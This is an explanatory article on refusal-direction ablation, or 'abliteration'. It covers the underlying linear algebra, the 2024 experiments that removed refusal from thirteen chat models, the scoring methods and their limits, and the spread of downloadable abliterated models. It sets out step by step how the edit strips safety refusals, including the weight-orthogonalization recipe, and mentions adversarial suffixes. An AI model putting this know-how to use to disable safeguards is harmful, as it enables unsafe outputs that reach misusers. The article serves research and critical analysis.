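# Refusal-direction ablation: how far a one-direction edit to a language model reaches

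## Refusal, activation directions and three senses of a narrow edit

Refusal-direction ablation is an edit that stops a chat model (a language model built for conversation) from refusing most harmful requests. It deletes one direction from the lists of numbers that the model computes while producing each word of its answer. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues demonstrated it in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) on 13 chat models with publicly available weights (the numbers set during training). People have since applied it to many more models, usually under the name abliteration.

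The edit might change only refusal in a particular model, but we can't infer this from its one-line formula or from the label "refusal". The reasons depend on how refusal gets into a model and on what a direction is.

### How a chat model learns to refuse

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, on a large body of text. They add refusal later, in post-training, usually in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on prompts paired with the responses the developer wants. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own responses, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. For Llama 2, the Meta model family used in much of the early work on refusal, annotators wrote prompts they expected to produce unsafe answers, compared several responses to each prompt, and picked the safest. Meta then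 trained a scoring model on those choices.

Refusals in such training data have a stock form. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) splits them into a boilerplate statement of refusal and a rationale for it. The boilerplate did some harm because it taught models to rely on surface cues. Such a model may refuse to suggest where to shoot a good photo because the request contains the word "shoot". Training on the rationales alone reduced these false refusals and kept safety about the same.

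Newer models do not always refuse in this all-or-nothing way. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI changed its training method for GPT-5. The older method rewarded a model for correctly choosing which prompts to answer and which to refuse. OpenAI's o3, trained with the older method, fully answered one question about igniting a fireworks compound but flatly refused a differently worded request for the same information. The newer method scores the answer by multiplying a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. An unsafe answer therefore scores zero, while a general answer without operational detail can still score well. Research on refusal directions developed around the older behaviour, the flat "I can't help with that".

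None of this training creates a separate refusal module that someone could later remove. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three models of 8 or 9 billion weights with three post-training methods, and found that the method, as well as the data, changed how the models compute refusal.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token at each layer. A list of *d* numbers is also a vector, an arrow in a space of *d* dimensions. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer computes an update from the current vector and adds it to that vector. The running sum is called the residual stream.

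*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself. All the layers exchange information by "reading" from it and "writing" to it, and whatever one layer writes stays there unless another deletes it.

The residual stream has too few dimensions for every piece of information to have its own. Its width ranges from hundreds of dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage and colleagues count about 100 neurons (single computing units) for each of the stream's dimensions before the midpoint of a 50-layer model, and about 100 more for each dimension after it.

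The individual numbers in the list don't have to mean anything, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would leave the model's behaviour exactly the same. So researchers look for meaning in directions, which can involve all the coordinates at once.

### Concepts as directions

The practice of treating concepts as directions is older than chat models. In word vectors, "men" minus "women" is close to "king" minus "queen", an example that *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) uses to introduce the linear representation hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction, and the further an activation lies along it, the more strongly the concept is present. One activation can lie far along many directions at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an input that scores high on "tallness",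 "symmetry", "pyramid" and "peak", and perhaps on "Matterhorn" too.

The linear representation hypothesis has some theoretical support. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) shows in a simplified mathematical model that next-token prediction and the built-in tendencies of gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts the weights) together promote linear representations. It also confirms some of that model's predictions in Llama 2. But a survey, *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), lists the hypothesis among open questions, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that it is "not one hypothesis but a family". A refusal direction is therefore best treated as something to test in each model.

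### The formulas

Let x be an activation and r a direction of length 1.

- The projection of x on r measures how far x lies along r: r·x = r₁x₁ + r₂x₂ + … + r_d x_d. Multiplying r by this number gives the component of x along r.
- Cosine similarity measures how far two vectors a and b point the same way, whatever their lengths: cos(a, b) = (a·b) / (|a||b|). It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones.
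- The difference in means is the usual way to find a candidate direction. Average the activations on harmful prompts, average them on harmless prompts, and subtract: v = mean(x on harmful) − mean(x on harmless). Dividing v by its length gives r.
- Steering adds a fixed multiple of the direction during a run: x' = x + αr. A negative α subtracts it.
- Directional ablation deletes the component along r, however large or small it is: x' = x − r(r·x).
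- KL divergence measures how far an edit has moved the model's next-token probabilities from P to Q: D(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log(P(t)/Q(t)), summed over all tokens t. It is 0 only if nothing has moved. If an edit takes two possible tokens from probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 each, the divergence is about 0.37.

Weight orthogonalization makes the ablation permanent. It applies the same subtraction to every matrix W that writes into the residual stream, replacing W with W' = W − r(rᵀW), so no layer can write along r.

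Two dimensions are enough to see what ablation does. Take r = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1). The projection is r·x = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so the component along r is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), and

x' = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6).

The new vector is perpendicular to r, since 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0, so a second ablation would not change it. Another activation, y = (1.4, 0.2), has a projection of 1 on r, and ablation sends it to (0.8, −0.6) as well. The two activations differed only along r, so after the edit no later layer can distinguish them. Steering with α = −2 moves every activation by the same amount, which preserves the difference between x and y. It also takes x to (0.8, −0.6), but it takes y to (0.2, −1.4), which has a projection of −1 on r.

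### Three senses of narrow

People who call an edit like this narrow may mean that it is small arithmetically. GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, has a residual stream of 1,600 dimensions, and ablating one direction would leave the other 1,599 unchanged. But the edit is larger than that count suggests, because researchers usually delete the direction at every layer and every token position.

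They may also mean that it is simple to describe. "Removes refusal" is short, and anyone can understand it.

People who call an edit narrow may also mean that its effect on behaviour is limited, so that the model stops refusing and otherwise acts as before. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) make roughly this a formal requirement, which they call "surgical ablation". Deleting the direction should make the model answer harmful prompts that it used to refuse, "while preserving normal behavior on harmless inputs". To enforce the second half, they penalise KL divergence on harmless prompts when searching for directions. This is a sensible measure, but it covers only the prompts they chose to include, and no one can tell from a single number which behaviour changed.

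Small arithmetic does not guarantee limited behaviour, and the two-dimensional example already contains one reason. Suppose that a later layer reads the stream along s = (1, 0) for some unrelated purpose, say how formal the answer should be. Before the ablation it gets s·x = 2, and afterwards it gets 0.8. In general

s·x' = s·x − (s·r)(r·x),

so every reading that overlaps with r shifts, in proportion to the overlap. The cosine similarity here is 0.6, which is large. Two random directions in 1,600 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.025 in size, so most overlaps may be trivial. But a trained model's directions are not random, and somebody has to measure the overlaps that matter.

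Wollschläger and colleagues found that intervening on one direction can affect another even when the two are perpendicular, and so have zero overlap. A layer may read along r, apply a non-linear function and write its output along s, in which case deleting r changes s in later layers.

Fine-tuning results also count against using an edit's size to judge how far its effects reach. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen2.5 models on examples of insecure code while limiting the weight changes to a chosen rank (roughly, the number of independent directions a change can use). In the 32-billion-weight model, rank-1 changes produced the most misbehaviour outside coding. As the rank rose to 64, that broad misbehaviour fell almost to zero while insecure coding increased. This is a counterexample to the general rule that smaller edits have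 narrower effects, but smaller models did not show the pattern and fine-tuning is not ablation, so it does not predict what ablating a refusal direction will do.

A simple description guarantees even less, because the researcher chooses the label. The researcher subtracts the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on another, sees refusals disappear when the resulting vector is removed, and names the vector after that effect. The vector also includes any other average difference between the two sets, such as topic or tone, even though the name refers only to refusal.

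The behavioural sense matters to auditors because they would like to rely on earlier tests of the original model. If an edited model arrives with the note "refusal removed" and the edit is limited in behaviour, they can still rely on those tests for everything except refusal. If the edit has off-target effects, meaning changes that its description does not mention, each earlier result is open to doubt until someone repeats the test. The behavioural sense also matters to developers. Nguyen and colleagues list the ability to correct safety behaviour through small, targeted edits among the properties they would want from safe alignment, and unknown side effects would make such corrections much less useful. *Rogue Scalpel*, a post about steering that breaks refusal as a side effect, calls for tools to catch effects of this kind.

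### Steering vectors and refusal before 2024

Researchers were changing model outputs through activations well before anyone looked for refusal in those activations. Early methods needed an auxiliary classifier or a fresh optimisation for each vector. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) needed only a subtraction. They ran the model on "Love" and on "Hate", took the difference between the activations, and added it during later runs. A vector for weddings put wedding-related words into over 90% of GPT-2-XL's completions, against about 2% without it. They were already concerned about off-target effects, so they tested whether the steered models kept their general knowledge.

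In the summer of 2023, Nina Rimsky's *Red teaming language models via activation engineering* described a "refusal vector" for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, built from pairs of answers in which one declined a question and the other responded to it. When Rimsky subtracted the vector from the model's activations, the model described stereotypes that it normally would not. It also claimed to feel sadness, to be conscious, to want more power and to love cereal. These are single examples. Many of the paired questions asked for opinions, so answers such as "I'm just an AI, I don't have personal opinions" may have counted as refusals, a broader use of the word than an outsider would expect.

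Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, then gathered such methods into one programme. Their operations include projecting out a direction, which uses the same formula as ablation. They found a harmfulness direction in Vicuna-13B that distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 90% accuracy. In two of their other results, a vector had effects that its label doesn't indicate. Adding a "happiness" vector to the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model raised its compliance with 500 harmful instructions from 0 to 100%, while a "sadness" vector left it at 0. A vector built only from examples of racial bias also had the welcome effect of reducing biased assumptions about gender and occupation.

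Steering also gave only crude control over refusal. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, formerly Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) covers seven behaviours, including refusal. On 50 multiple-choice questions, the 13-billion-weight model gave the refusing answer an average probability of 0.78 without steering. Subtracting the refusal vector lowered this to 0.56, and adding it raised it to 0.86. Larger multiples of the vector degraded the model's free text.

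In *Refusal mechanisms* (December 2023), Andy Arditi and colleagues looked for the parts of Llama 2 that make it refuse requests. They compared requests such as how to make a bomb and how to make a pie, and traced a refusal signal to six attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They took the average difference in those heads' outputs between harmful and harmless requests as a "refusal direction". Adding it made the model refuse to explain how to make a smoothie, and subtracting it suppressed refusal of a harmful request. But disabling the six heads did not stop the model refusing, which suggested that refusal had other routes through the network.

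A month later Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, used the same phrase for a direction they computed differently. For each of eight chat models, they sampled 20 responses to each of 200 matched questions and fitted the direction along which the probability of refusal rose. Safety prompts, which are standing instructions telling a model to be careful, typically moved both harmful and harmless questions along this direction. One such prompt raised Llama 2's refusal rate on harmless questions from 4% to 21%. By then "refusal direction" could mean a vector computed from answer choices, attention heads or fitted refusal rates, and these vectors were not necessarily the same.

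## The 2024 experiments that removed one direction from thirteen models

Before they tried deleting a direction, Andy Arditi and colleagues traced refusal to particular attention heads. They could make out only a rough outline of a circuit, and it taught them little about how refusal works. They then looked for a pattern in the residual stream that all the parts of the network that cause refusal might share. Their April 2024 preview, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, states the hypothesis that many different harmful requests produce the same intermediate feature, and that once this feature is in the stream, the model writes in a "should refuse" mode.

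If the hypothesis is right, erasing the feature should stop the model refusing harmful requests, and injecting it should make the model refuse harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues tested both predictions on 13 chat models in the full paper, which appeared in June 2024 and then at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference.

The team acknowledged in its preview that much of the method already existed. In earlier work, adding a harmfulness direction had raised Vicuna-13B's refusals of harmless prompts by 8 percentage points, and in 2023 Belrose and colleagues had erased concepts (part of speech and gender) at every layer of a model. But nobody had reported switching off refusal in free-text answers by deleting a direction, or making that deletion permanent in the weights. Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, later called it a fallback idea and said he had underrated it because "X is a single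 direction" already seemed like standard wisdom for most concepts.

### One vector for each model

The 13 models come from five families:

- Qwen, with 1.8, 7, 14 and 72 billion weights
- Yi, with 6 and 34 billion
- Gemma, with 2 and 7 billion
- Llama 2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion
- Llama 3, with 8 and 70 billion

During post-training, Qwen and Yi learned to refuse mainly from example responses, while Gemma and the Llama models also trained on preferences between responses. A result that holds in all five families is therefore unlikely to be specific to one company's training method.

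Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model. The harmful instructions came from collections that researchers use to test safety training, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday tasks. The team recorded activations at the last few tokens of the prompt, after the model had processed the whole request but before it began its response. Those tokens belong to the chat template, the fixed text that closes the user's turn and opens the model's, so they are the same for every request.

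The difference in means gives one candidate vector for each layer and each of these token positions. For each model, the team kept the one candidate that did best on a separate set of prompts under a fixed selection rule. They used that vector for all harmful requests to the model, whether the requests concerned malware, fraud or harassment.

The preview includes a plot that made this look promising. It shows activations along the directions in which they varied most, and the first of these directions alone separated harmful from harmless prompts. After a certain layer, that direction matched the difference in means. The preview calls this strong evidence that refusal occupies one dimension, but the plot doesn't justify that claim. The models refused nearly all the harmful prompts and answered the harmless ones, so a direction that represents harmfulness rather than refusal would produce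 the same plot. Only an intervention can show that the model uses the direction when it refuses.

### Deleting the direction and adding it

In the first test, Arditi and colleagues deleted the direction while the model ran. They applied directional ablation to the residual stream at every layer and every token position, in both the prompt and the answer. If they had deleted the component along this direction at only one layer, a later layer could have added it back.

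The experiments tested the edited models on 100 harmful requests from *JailbreakBench* (2024), a public collection covering ten categories, including disinformation, fraud, malware and privacy. The unedited models refused nearly all of the requests. Deleting the direction sharply reduced refusals in all 13 models, and most of the answers then contained unsafe material. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the share of answers counted as refusals fell from 95% to 1%.

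In the second test, they added the direction while the model worked on 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca. They added the difference in means at its original length, at every token position but only at the layer it came from. At that length, the addition moves the average harmless activation onto the average harmful one. The models then refused requests that they would normally have answered.

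The preview gives two examples from the 7-billion-weight Gemma. Asked for five books on machine learning, the model declined, saying that a list "would be unethical and potentially harmful". Asked why gamification matters in education, it replied that gamification can be harmful and addictive and has no place there. Both replies cited harm as a reason, so adding the direction evidently did more than put "I'm sorry" at the front of an answer.

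The two tests support each other. The deletion suggests that these models need something along the direction in order to refuse, and the addition suggests that adding it is often enough to cause refusal. Either result alone would be easier to explain in other ways. For example, a badly damaged model might stop refusing because it no longer understands requests, but damage would be unlikely to make a model refuse to list books. The tests are not exact opposites, though, because the team deleted the direction everywhere but added it at only one layer, and chose each vector mainly for how well deletion worked.

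Arditi and colleagues also tested how an adversarial suffix affects the refusal direction. Such a suffix is a string of odd-looking text that makes a model comply when appended to a harmful request. In the 1.8-billion-weight Qwen model, one suffix reduced activations along the refusal direction on harmful requests to about the level for harmless ones, while a random suffix did not. The attention heads that normally contribute most to the direction had shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. This is a useful check because the suffix works through the prompt, with no edit to the activations, though it covers only one suffix on one small model.

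The paper does not report a control that deletes a random direction, so it leaves open whether deleting any direction at every layer would have reduced refusal. Later evidence makes that unlikely. *Centered Ablation* (2026), which studies an edit at the last layer only, reports that using a random direction at the same strength did not make three models answer harmful requests more often. A random direction is still a weak control, because deleting it removes almost nothing. In the smaller Llama 3, whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, a random direction carries on average 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length. A difference in means between two harmless topics would be a stronger control, because activations vary considerably along such a vector.

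### How the two scores work and where they disagree

Arditi and colleagues scored every answer to a harmful request twice. The refusal score is 1 if the answer contains at least one phrase from a fixed list, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and 0 otherwise. The safety score is 1 if Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta that takes in the request and the answer together, labels the answer safe, and 0 if it labels it unsafe. The published figures are averages over the 100 requests. For the smaller Llama 3:

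| Score | Original model | Direction deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Safety | 0.97 | 0.15 |

After the deletion, only one answer in 100 contained a stock refusal phrase, but the classifier classified 15 as safe. At least 14 answers were therefore classified as safe without containing a refusal phrase. Such answers may be vague, change the subject, misunderstand the request or make no sense. Some requests in the benchmark also fall under headings such as expert advice, where a compliant answer may be fairly innocuous.

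The refusal score can also count compliance as refusal. A model that apologises and then complies gets a refusal score of 1 and a safety score of 0. So does a model that drafts a fraudulent email containing the words "I'm sorry for the delay", because "I'm sorry" counts as a refusal anywhere in the answer.

The team used two scores because each has a different weakness. A phrase list takes little compute and is easy to inspect, but it only detects particular wording. The classifier assesses content, which is closer to what people worry about, but its mistakes are harder to predict. *JailbreakBench* found that Llama Guard 2 agreed with the human labels 87.7% of the time on 300 prompts and responses labelled by three experts. The experts agreed with one another about 95% of the time.

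An error rate of around 12% is far too small to explain the fall in the safety score from 0.97 to 0.15. But it is about as large as the gap of 14 answers, so the exact number of answers that were neither refusals nor harmful is not very reliable.

Later work gives more reason for caution about exact values. *A Coin Flip for Safety* checked automatic safety judges against 6,642 human-verified labels and found that they often did little better than chance when attacks or unfamiliar models changed the style of the answers. An edited model is unfamiliar in this sense.

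Phrase lists also become less reliable after an edit. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared a phrase list with an automatic judge on original and edited versions of newer models. In the main part of the study, their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), fell from 0.73 on the originals to 0.40 on the edited versions. Part of that fall may be an artefact, because kappa tends to be low when nearly all the labels are the same. But the two methods' refusal rates also differed by an average of 7 percentage points per model, and neither was consistently higher.

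The two scores in the 2024 experiments have different weaknesses, and both changed by a large amount in the same direction. This is good evidence that the deletion suppressed refusal and that many harmful answers followed. It is weaker evidence of how many of those answers would have helped someone who meant harm, because neither score measures that.

### Why the deletion can move into the weights

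Deleting a direction while a model is running requires control over the software that runs it. Arditi and colleagues showed that weight orthogonalization has exactly the same effect, and the edited weights can run on ordinary software. The proof uses only the fact that a transformer builds its residual stream by addition.

Write P for directional ablation, so that Px = x − r(r·x). Two properties of P are enough:

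- P(a + b) = Pa + Pb, so it makes no difference whether one deletes from a sum or from its parts.
- Px = x whenever x has no component along r.

Model A has its original weights, and P is applied to its residual stream after every addition. Model B runs without this step, but each matrix W that writes to the stream is replaced with W' = PW = W − r(rᵀW).

1. At the start, the embedding matrix turns each token into a vector e. Model A deletes from it and holds Pe. Model B's edited embedding matrix produces Pe directly. The two streams are identical, and neither has a component along r.
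2. Suppose the streams are still identical when they reach some attention or feed-forward block (the two kinds of component in a layer), and call the shared vector x. The block reads the stream through weights that the edit leaves alone, so it computes the same internal vector t in both models.
3. In model A, the block writes Wt, and the stream becomes x + Wt. The deletion then gives P(x + Wt) = Px + PWt = x + PWt.
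4. In model B, the block writes W't = PWt, and the stream becomes x + PWt. This is the same vector as in model A, and again it has no component along r.
5. The argument repeats for the next block, and so on to the last one. Both models therefore end with the same stream, assign the same probabilities to the next token, and write the same text, apart from rounding.

The two-dimensional example from earlier shows one such step, with r = (0.6, 0.8), a stream that already holds x = (0.8, −0.6), and a block that writes (1, 0). In model A, the sum is (1.8, −0.6), and its projection on r is 0.6. Subtracting 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) gives (1.44, −1.08). In model B, the edited block writes (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48), and adding this to x also gives (1.44, −1.08).

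The proof works only if the edit covers everything that writes to the stream. That includes the embedding matrix, the table of position vectors in models that have one, the output matrices of all attention and feed-forward blocks, and any constant terms those blocks add. If the edit leaves out the embedding matrix, for instance, the stream starts with a component along r that no later block removes.

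The proof also assumes that a block's output goes into the stream unchanged. Young points out that several newer model families first rescale the output, multiplying each coordinate by its own learned factor. This can bring back a component along r, so the same formula that fully deletes the direction in other models may delete it only partially in these. In the example, factors of 1 and 2 would turn the edited output (0.64, −0.48) into (0.64, −0.96), which has a projection of −0.384 on r. Correcting a variant of the edit for these factors lowered refusal in all four affected models that Young tested, by 3 to 20 percentage points.

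Because the two methods are equivalent, findings about deleting the direction during a run also apply to the permanent edit, and vice versa, provided that both cover the same writes.

The edit changes each matrix W only by r(rᵀW), which has rank 1, so the 4,096 numbers in r are enough to describe it. But it slightly shifts nearly all the weights in the matrices it changes. The smaller Llama 3 has 32 layers with two writing blocks each, which makes 65 matrices together with the embedding. These hold about 2.9 billion of the model's 8 billion weights, so comparing the weight files from before and after the edit would show changes in more than a third of the model.

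### Checking that the edit does more than block words

Deleting a direction might suppress refusal only because it makes phrases like "I'm sorry, but I can't" less likely, leaving the model without its usual way of starting a refusal. The refusal score would fall in that case too, since it is based on those same phrases.

Arditi and colleagues checked this by asking edited models to recite a standard refusal. The models did so, though they no longer produced it in response to a harmful request. The deletion must therefore act on something before the choice of words, for example the decision to refuse or the recognition that there is a reason to. The harm-related reasons that Gemma gave for refusing harmless requests fit this account.

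The recitation test rules out only one of several explanations. Copying a sentence from the prompt is easy for a language model and may use quite different mechanisms from refusing. The test therefore can't show that the edit left everything connected with refusal intact except the decision itself.

The paper also prints the original and edited models' answers to harmless instructions side by side, and they look nearly the same. This suggests that the edit leaves a model's general command of language intact, since serious damage would show in these answers. But the instructions are everyday tasks that gave the original models no reason to hesitate. The examples would therefore be unlikely to reveal a change in how a model handles a medical question, an uncertain fact or a slightly worrying request.

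In one set of examples in the same appendix, however, the edited model gave a muddled account of its own behaviour when the researchers asked it about refusal. They presented this as a curiosity, and a few conversations can't establish how common it is. But the edit affected the answer to an ordinary, harmless question, which no one would expect from the phrase "removes refusal".

### The claim that the edit is surgical

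The paper's abstract describes a method that "surgically disables refusal with minimal effect on other capabilities". The results support this most strongly when taken together. Deleting one vector per model was enough to suppress refusal of many kinds of harmful requests, and adding the same vector induced refusal. The edited models could still recite a refusal, answered everyday instructions much as before, and mostly kept their scores on standard benchmarks.

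Weight orthogonalization is also less likely to cause accidental changes than the older method of removing refusal, which was to fine-tune a model on harmful examples. Fine-tuning can change a model in any way that lowers its error on those examples, and it may also teach new content or a new style. Weight orthogonalization uses no harmful answers and no training. Once the vector is chosen, a formula determines the rest of the edit. If the vector carries refusal and nothing else that the model uses, the edit removes only refusal.

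The claim is weakest on that last condition. The experiments directly test whether refusal depends on the direction, but not whether anything else does. The only evidence on that is benchmark averages and a few printed answers. "Minimal effect on other capabilities" is a fair summary of those measurements, but "surgically" goes further by suggesting that the researchers knew what the direction encoded and removed only that.

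In some models, how well the edit suppressed refusal depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. On another benchmark, HarmBench, the edited 7-billion-weight Llama 2 complied with 79.9% of harmful requests without its default system prompt, but with only 22.6% with it.

Arditi and colleagues are more careful in their discussion of limitations than in the abstract. They describe the work as an existence proof that a direction with these effects exists in each of the 13 models. They do not claim to have found the best one, and they say their method of finding it relies on several heuristics and is probably not optimal. An existence proof also doesn't show that no other direction would work, or that this one is free of unrelated content. They had already suggested in the preview that a better method might give a "cleaner" direction.

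The 2024 paper also warns that its finding may not hold for larger models or for later ones trained differently. Young's results from November 2026 support this concern. Young tested a tuned version of the difference-in-means edit on eight models released between 2024 and 2026, with 22 to 32 billion weights. After the edit, the models still refused between 28.5% and 90.1% of 972 harmful prompts. The edit did not reduce refusals in the 31-billion-weight Gemma 4, which refused 89.3% of the prompts before it and 90.1% after.

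These figures rule out the assumption that the 2024 recipe will switch off refusal in every chat model, but they do not overturn the 2024 result. Young did not edit the embedding matrix, allowed only edits that barely changed the models' first-token probabilities on harmless prompts, and stopped each search after a fixed number of attempts. Half of the models were also of a kind in which learned factors can restore part of the direction.

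Arditi and colleagues list how they measured coherence as another weakness. By coherence they mean, roughly, whether a chat model still works properly. They consider every measure they used flawed in some way, and hoped that several different ones would together give a broad picture. Using several measures helps when they fail in different ways, but it leaves untested any behaviour that none of them covers, and the surgical claim is about all of the model's behaviour.

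Finally, they caution that the name "refusal direction" is not a claim about what the direction represents. It might represent "harm" or "danger", or it might have no simple interpretation. They also found signs of the direction in base models, which have had no chat training.

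## What downloadable abliterated models contain

Arditi and colleagues published their preview in April 2024, and within weeks a pseudonymous developer called FailSpy was releasing edited models based on it. One of them, *kappa-3-phi-abliterated*, came out on 6 May, according to its Featherless listing (2024). FailSpy coined "abliterated" from "ablate" and "obliterated", mainly to distinguish these models from "uncensored" ones made by fine-tuning. This explanation comes from the model card (the description published with a model) for *Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct-abliterated-v3* on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model weights.

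In that card, FailSpy promised "no new or changed behaviour in any other respect from the original model". FailSpy also warned of quirks, asked users to report side effects, and wrote that this version seemed to hallucinate less than earlier ones. The promise therefore describes FailSpy's aim rather than a measured result. FailSpy also named the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 as the original, although the card accompanies the 8-billion-weight model, so FailSpy had evidently reused text from another model's card.

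The number of directions removed may already have varied. In an earlier *Llama-3-8B-Instruct-abliterated Model Card*, FailSpy described removing the strongest refusal "direction", while the later card uses the plural, "directions". The difference could be loose wording.

Maxime Labonne brought the term "abliteration" to a wider audience in June 2024 with the article *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration*. Removing the refusal direction had lowered the model's performance, so Labonne added a step to "heal" it. The released model therefore differs from the original in both the removed direction and the changes made by the healing step.

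### How many there are and who uses them

For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) looked for modified models on Hugging Face by searching for repositories (folders that usually hold one model each) whose names, tags or cards contained certain words. By 9 September 2025, the search had found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts, with 43,066,092 downloads.

The search words included "uncensored", "jailbreak", "unsafe" and "roleplay" as well as forms of "abliterated". The total therefore includes fine-tuned models and merges (blends of several models' weights), and Sokhansanj gives no separate figure for abliteration. Some of the models found through "roleplay" may have little to do with refusal.

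Download counts also don't show how many people use the models. Hugging Face doesn't publish downloads per person, and someone may download a model again each time they run it on a new cloud machine. But Sokhansanj's count also leaves out copies on other sites and 837 repositories for which he had no download figures. For comparison, one ordinary model, the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5, had 38.4 million downloads at the time.

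Different counting methods give different totals. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, found over 11,000 uncensored models by tracing which models people had made from others by fine-tuning, merging or compression, and which datasets they had used. In principle, this method can find uncensored models whose names don't identify them as uncensored.

The newest detailed count is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which covers January 2024 to early March 2026. An automatic classifier sorted the search results into 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies of such models, 547 merges and 178 datasets. 10a Labs did not check the classifier against human labels, so these counts are approximate. Still, they show that about two-thirds of the 12,360 repositories are compressed copies, and three accounts made 52% of those copies.

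Production sped up in November 2025, when a developer released software that automates the edit. 10a Labs estimates that people published about 89 originals a month before then and about 338 a month afterwards.

The best figure for abliteration alone comes from an NPR story published by Michigan Public, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. According to a US counterterrorism research consortium, they now outnumber models that lost their safeguards in other ways. Many of the 6,000 are probably compressed copies, which would make the number of separate edits lower.

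It is much harder to find out who uses abliterated models, because they run on people's own computers, where the original developers can't see the conversations. Michigan Public gives anecdotes about people making pornography, a user of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives, and a recommendation on a cybercrime forum. Its interviewees also mention cybersecurity research and simulations of terrorist attacks for law enforcement.

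10a Labs found 1,643 public applications on GitHub that build on uncensored models. General chatbots made up 37%, and cybersecurity tools and document processing 16% each. 10a Labs classified 25% of the applications as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. The applications are a poor guide to abliteration in particular, because 30% use a single family of uncensored models, while only 109 use models from the most prominent publisher of abliterated ones.

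### Different edits under one name

The 2024 edit used one vector for the whole model and removed the entire component along it at every layer. Several edits with the same name work differently.

One example comes from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a study of whether models can report changes to their own activations. It computed a separate difference in means for each of the 62 layers of Gemma3-27B. It also multiplied each deletion by a strength w:

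x' = x − w r(r·x).

With w = 1 this is ordinary directional ablation. In general, a strength of w leaves a projection of (1 − w)(r·x). In the earlier example, x had a projection of 2 on r, so a strength of 0.5 would leave 1, and 1.5 would overshoot to −1. The researchers divided the layers into 14 groups, each with its own strength, and automatically searched over the 14 values. A language model scored the answers to harmful prompts for harm and coherence.

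Gemma3-27B's residual stream has 5,376 dimensions, so the 2024 recipe would take 5,376 numbers to describe, while this edit's 62 vectors and 14 strengths take 333,326. These counts exaggerate the difference if neighbouring layers have similar vectors, which is plausible because they share a stream. But even with the vectors, the formula no longer determines the edit, because the strengths depend on which prompts the researchers used for the search and how the scoring model rated the answers.

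The same study used a simpler edit on four other models. It kept a vector for each layer but used one strength per model, choosing the lowest of six candidate strengths that got past refusal on at least three of ten harmful prompts. All six were below a third, so no single layer removed most of the component. But if 20 layers each removed a tenth of the same component and no layer wrote any of it back, only about 12% would remain. Even so, a model could meet the threshold and still refuse seven of the ten prompts. The study calls both edits abliteration.

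Using a different vector at each layer also invalidates the proof that ablation during a run is equivalent to weight orthogonalization, because the proof assumes that the stream has no component along r when it reaches the next block. Suppose an early layer's direction is (1, 0), a later layer's is (0.6, 0.8), and the stream reaches the later layer as (0, 2). Ablation during the run removes the stream's component of 1.6 along the later direction. Orthogonalizing the later layer's weights removes that direction only from what the layer writes, so the 1.6 stays in the stream. With layer-specific vectors, a result from ablation during a run may therefore not hold for a downloadable model made from the same vectors.

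The account with the largest public catalogue of abliterated models has not fully published its procedure, as Fafuła (2026) points out in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*. 10a Labs credit the account with 192 originals, from which other accounts have made about 1,800 compressed copies. Outsiders can recover part of the procedure by comparing weights. A community comparison on Hugging Face, *Gemma 4 12B Unified*, lists this publisher's edit of one model as a rank-1 change to 12 weight matrices in six middle layers. The 2024 recipe changes every matrix that writes to the residual stream. Because this edit leaves the other layers able to write along the refusal direction, it reduces the refusal signal without deleting the direction from the model.

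| Edit | Vectors | Where it acts | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | One for the model | Every layer | Full deletion |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Gemma3-27B | One for each of 62 layers | Every layer | 14 tuned values |
| Same study, four other models | One for each layer | Every layer | One partial value per model |
| Large publisher, Gemma 4 12B | Probably one | Six middle layers | Not stated |

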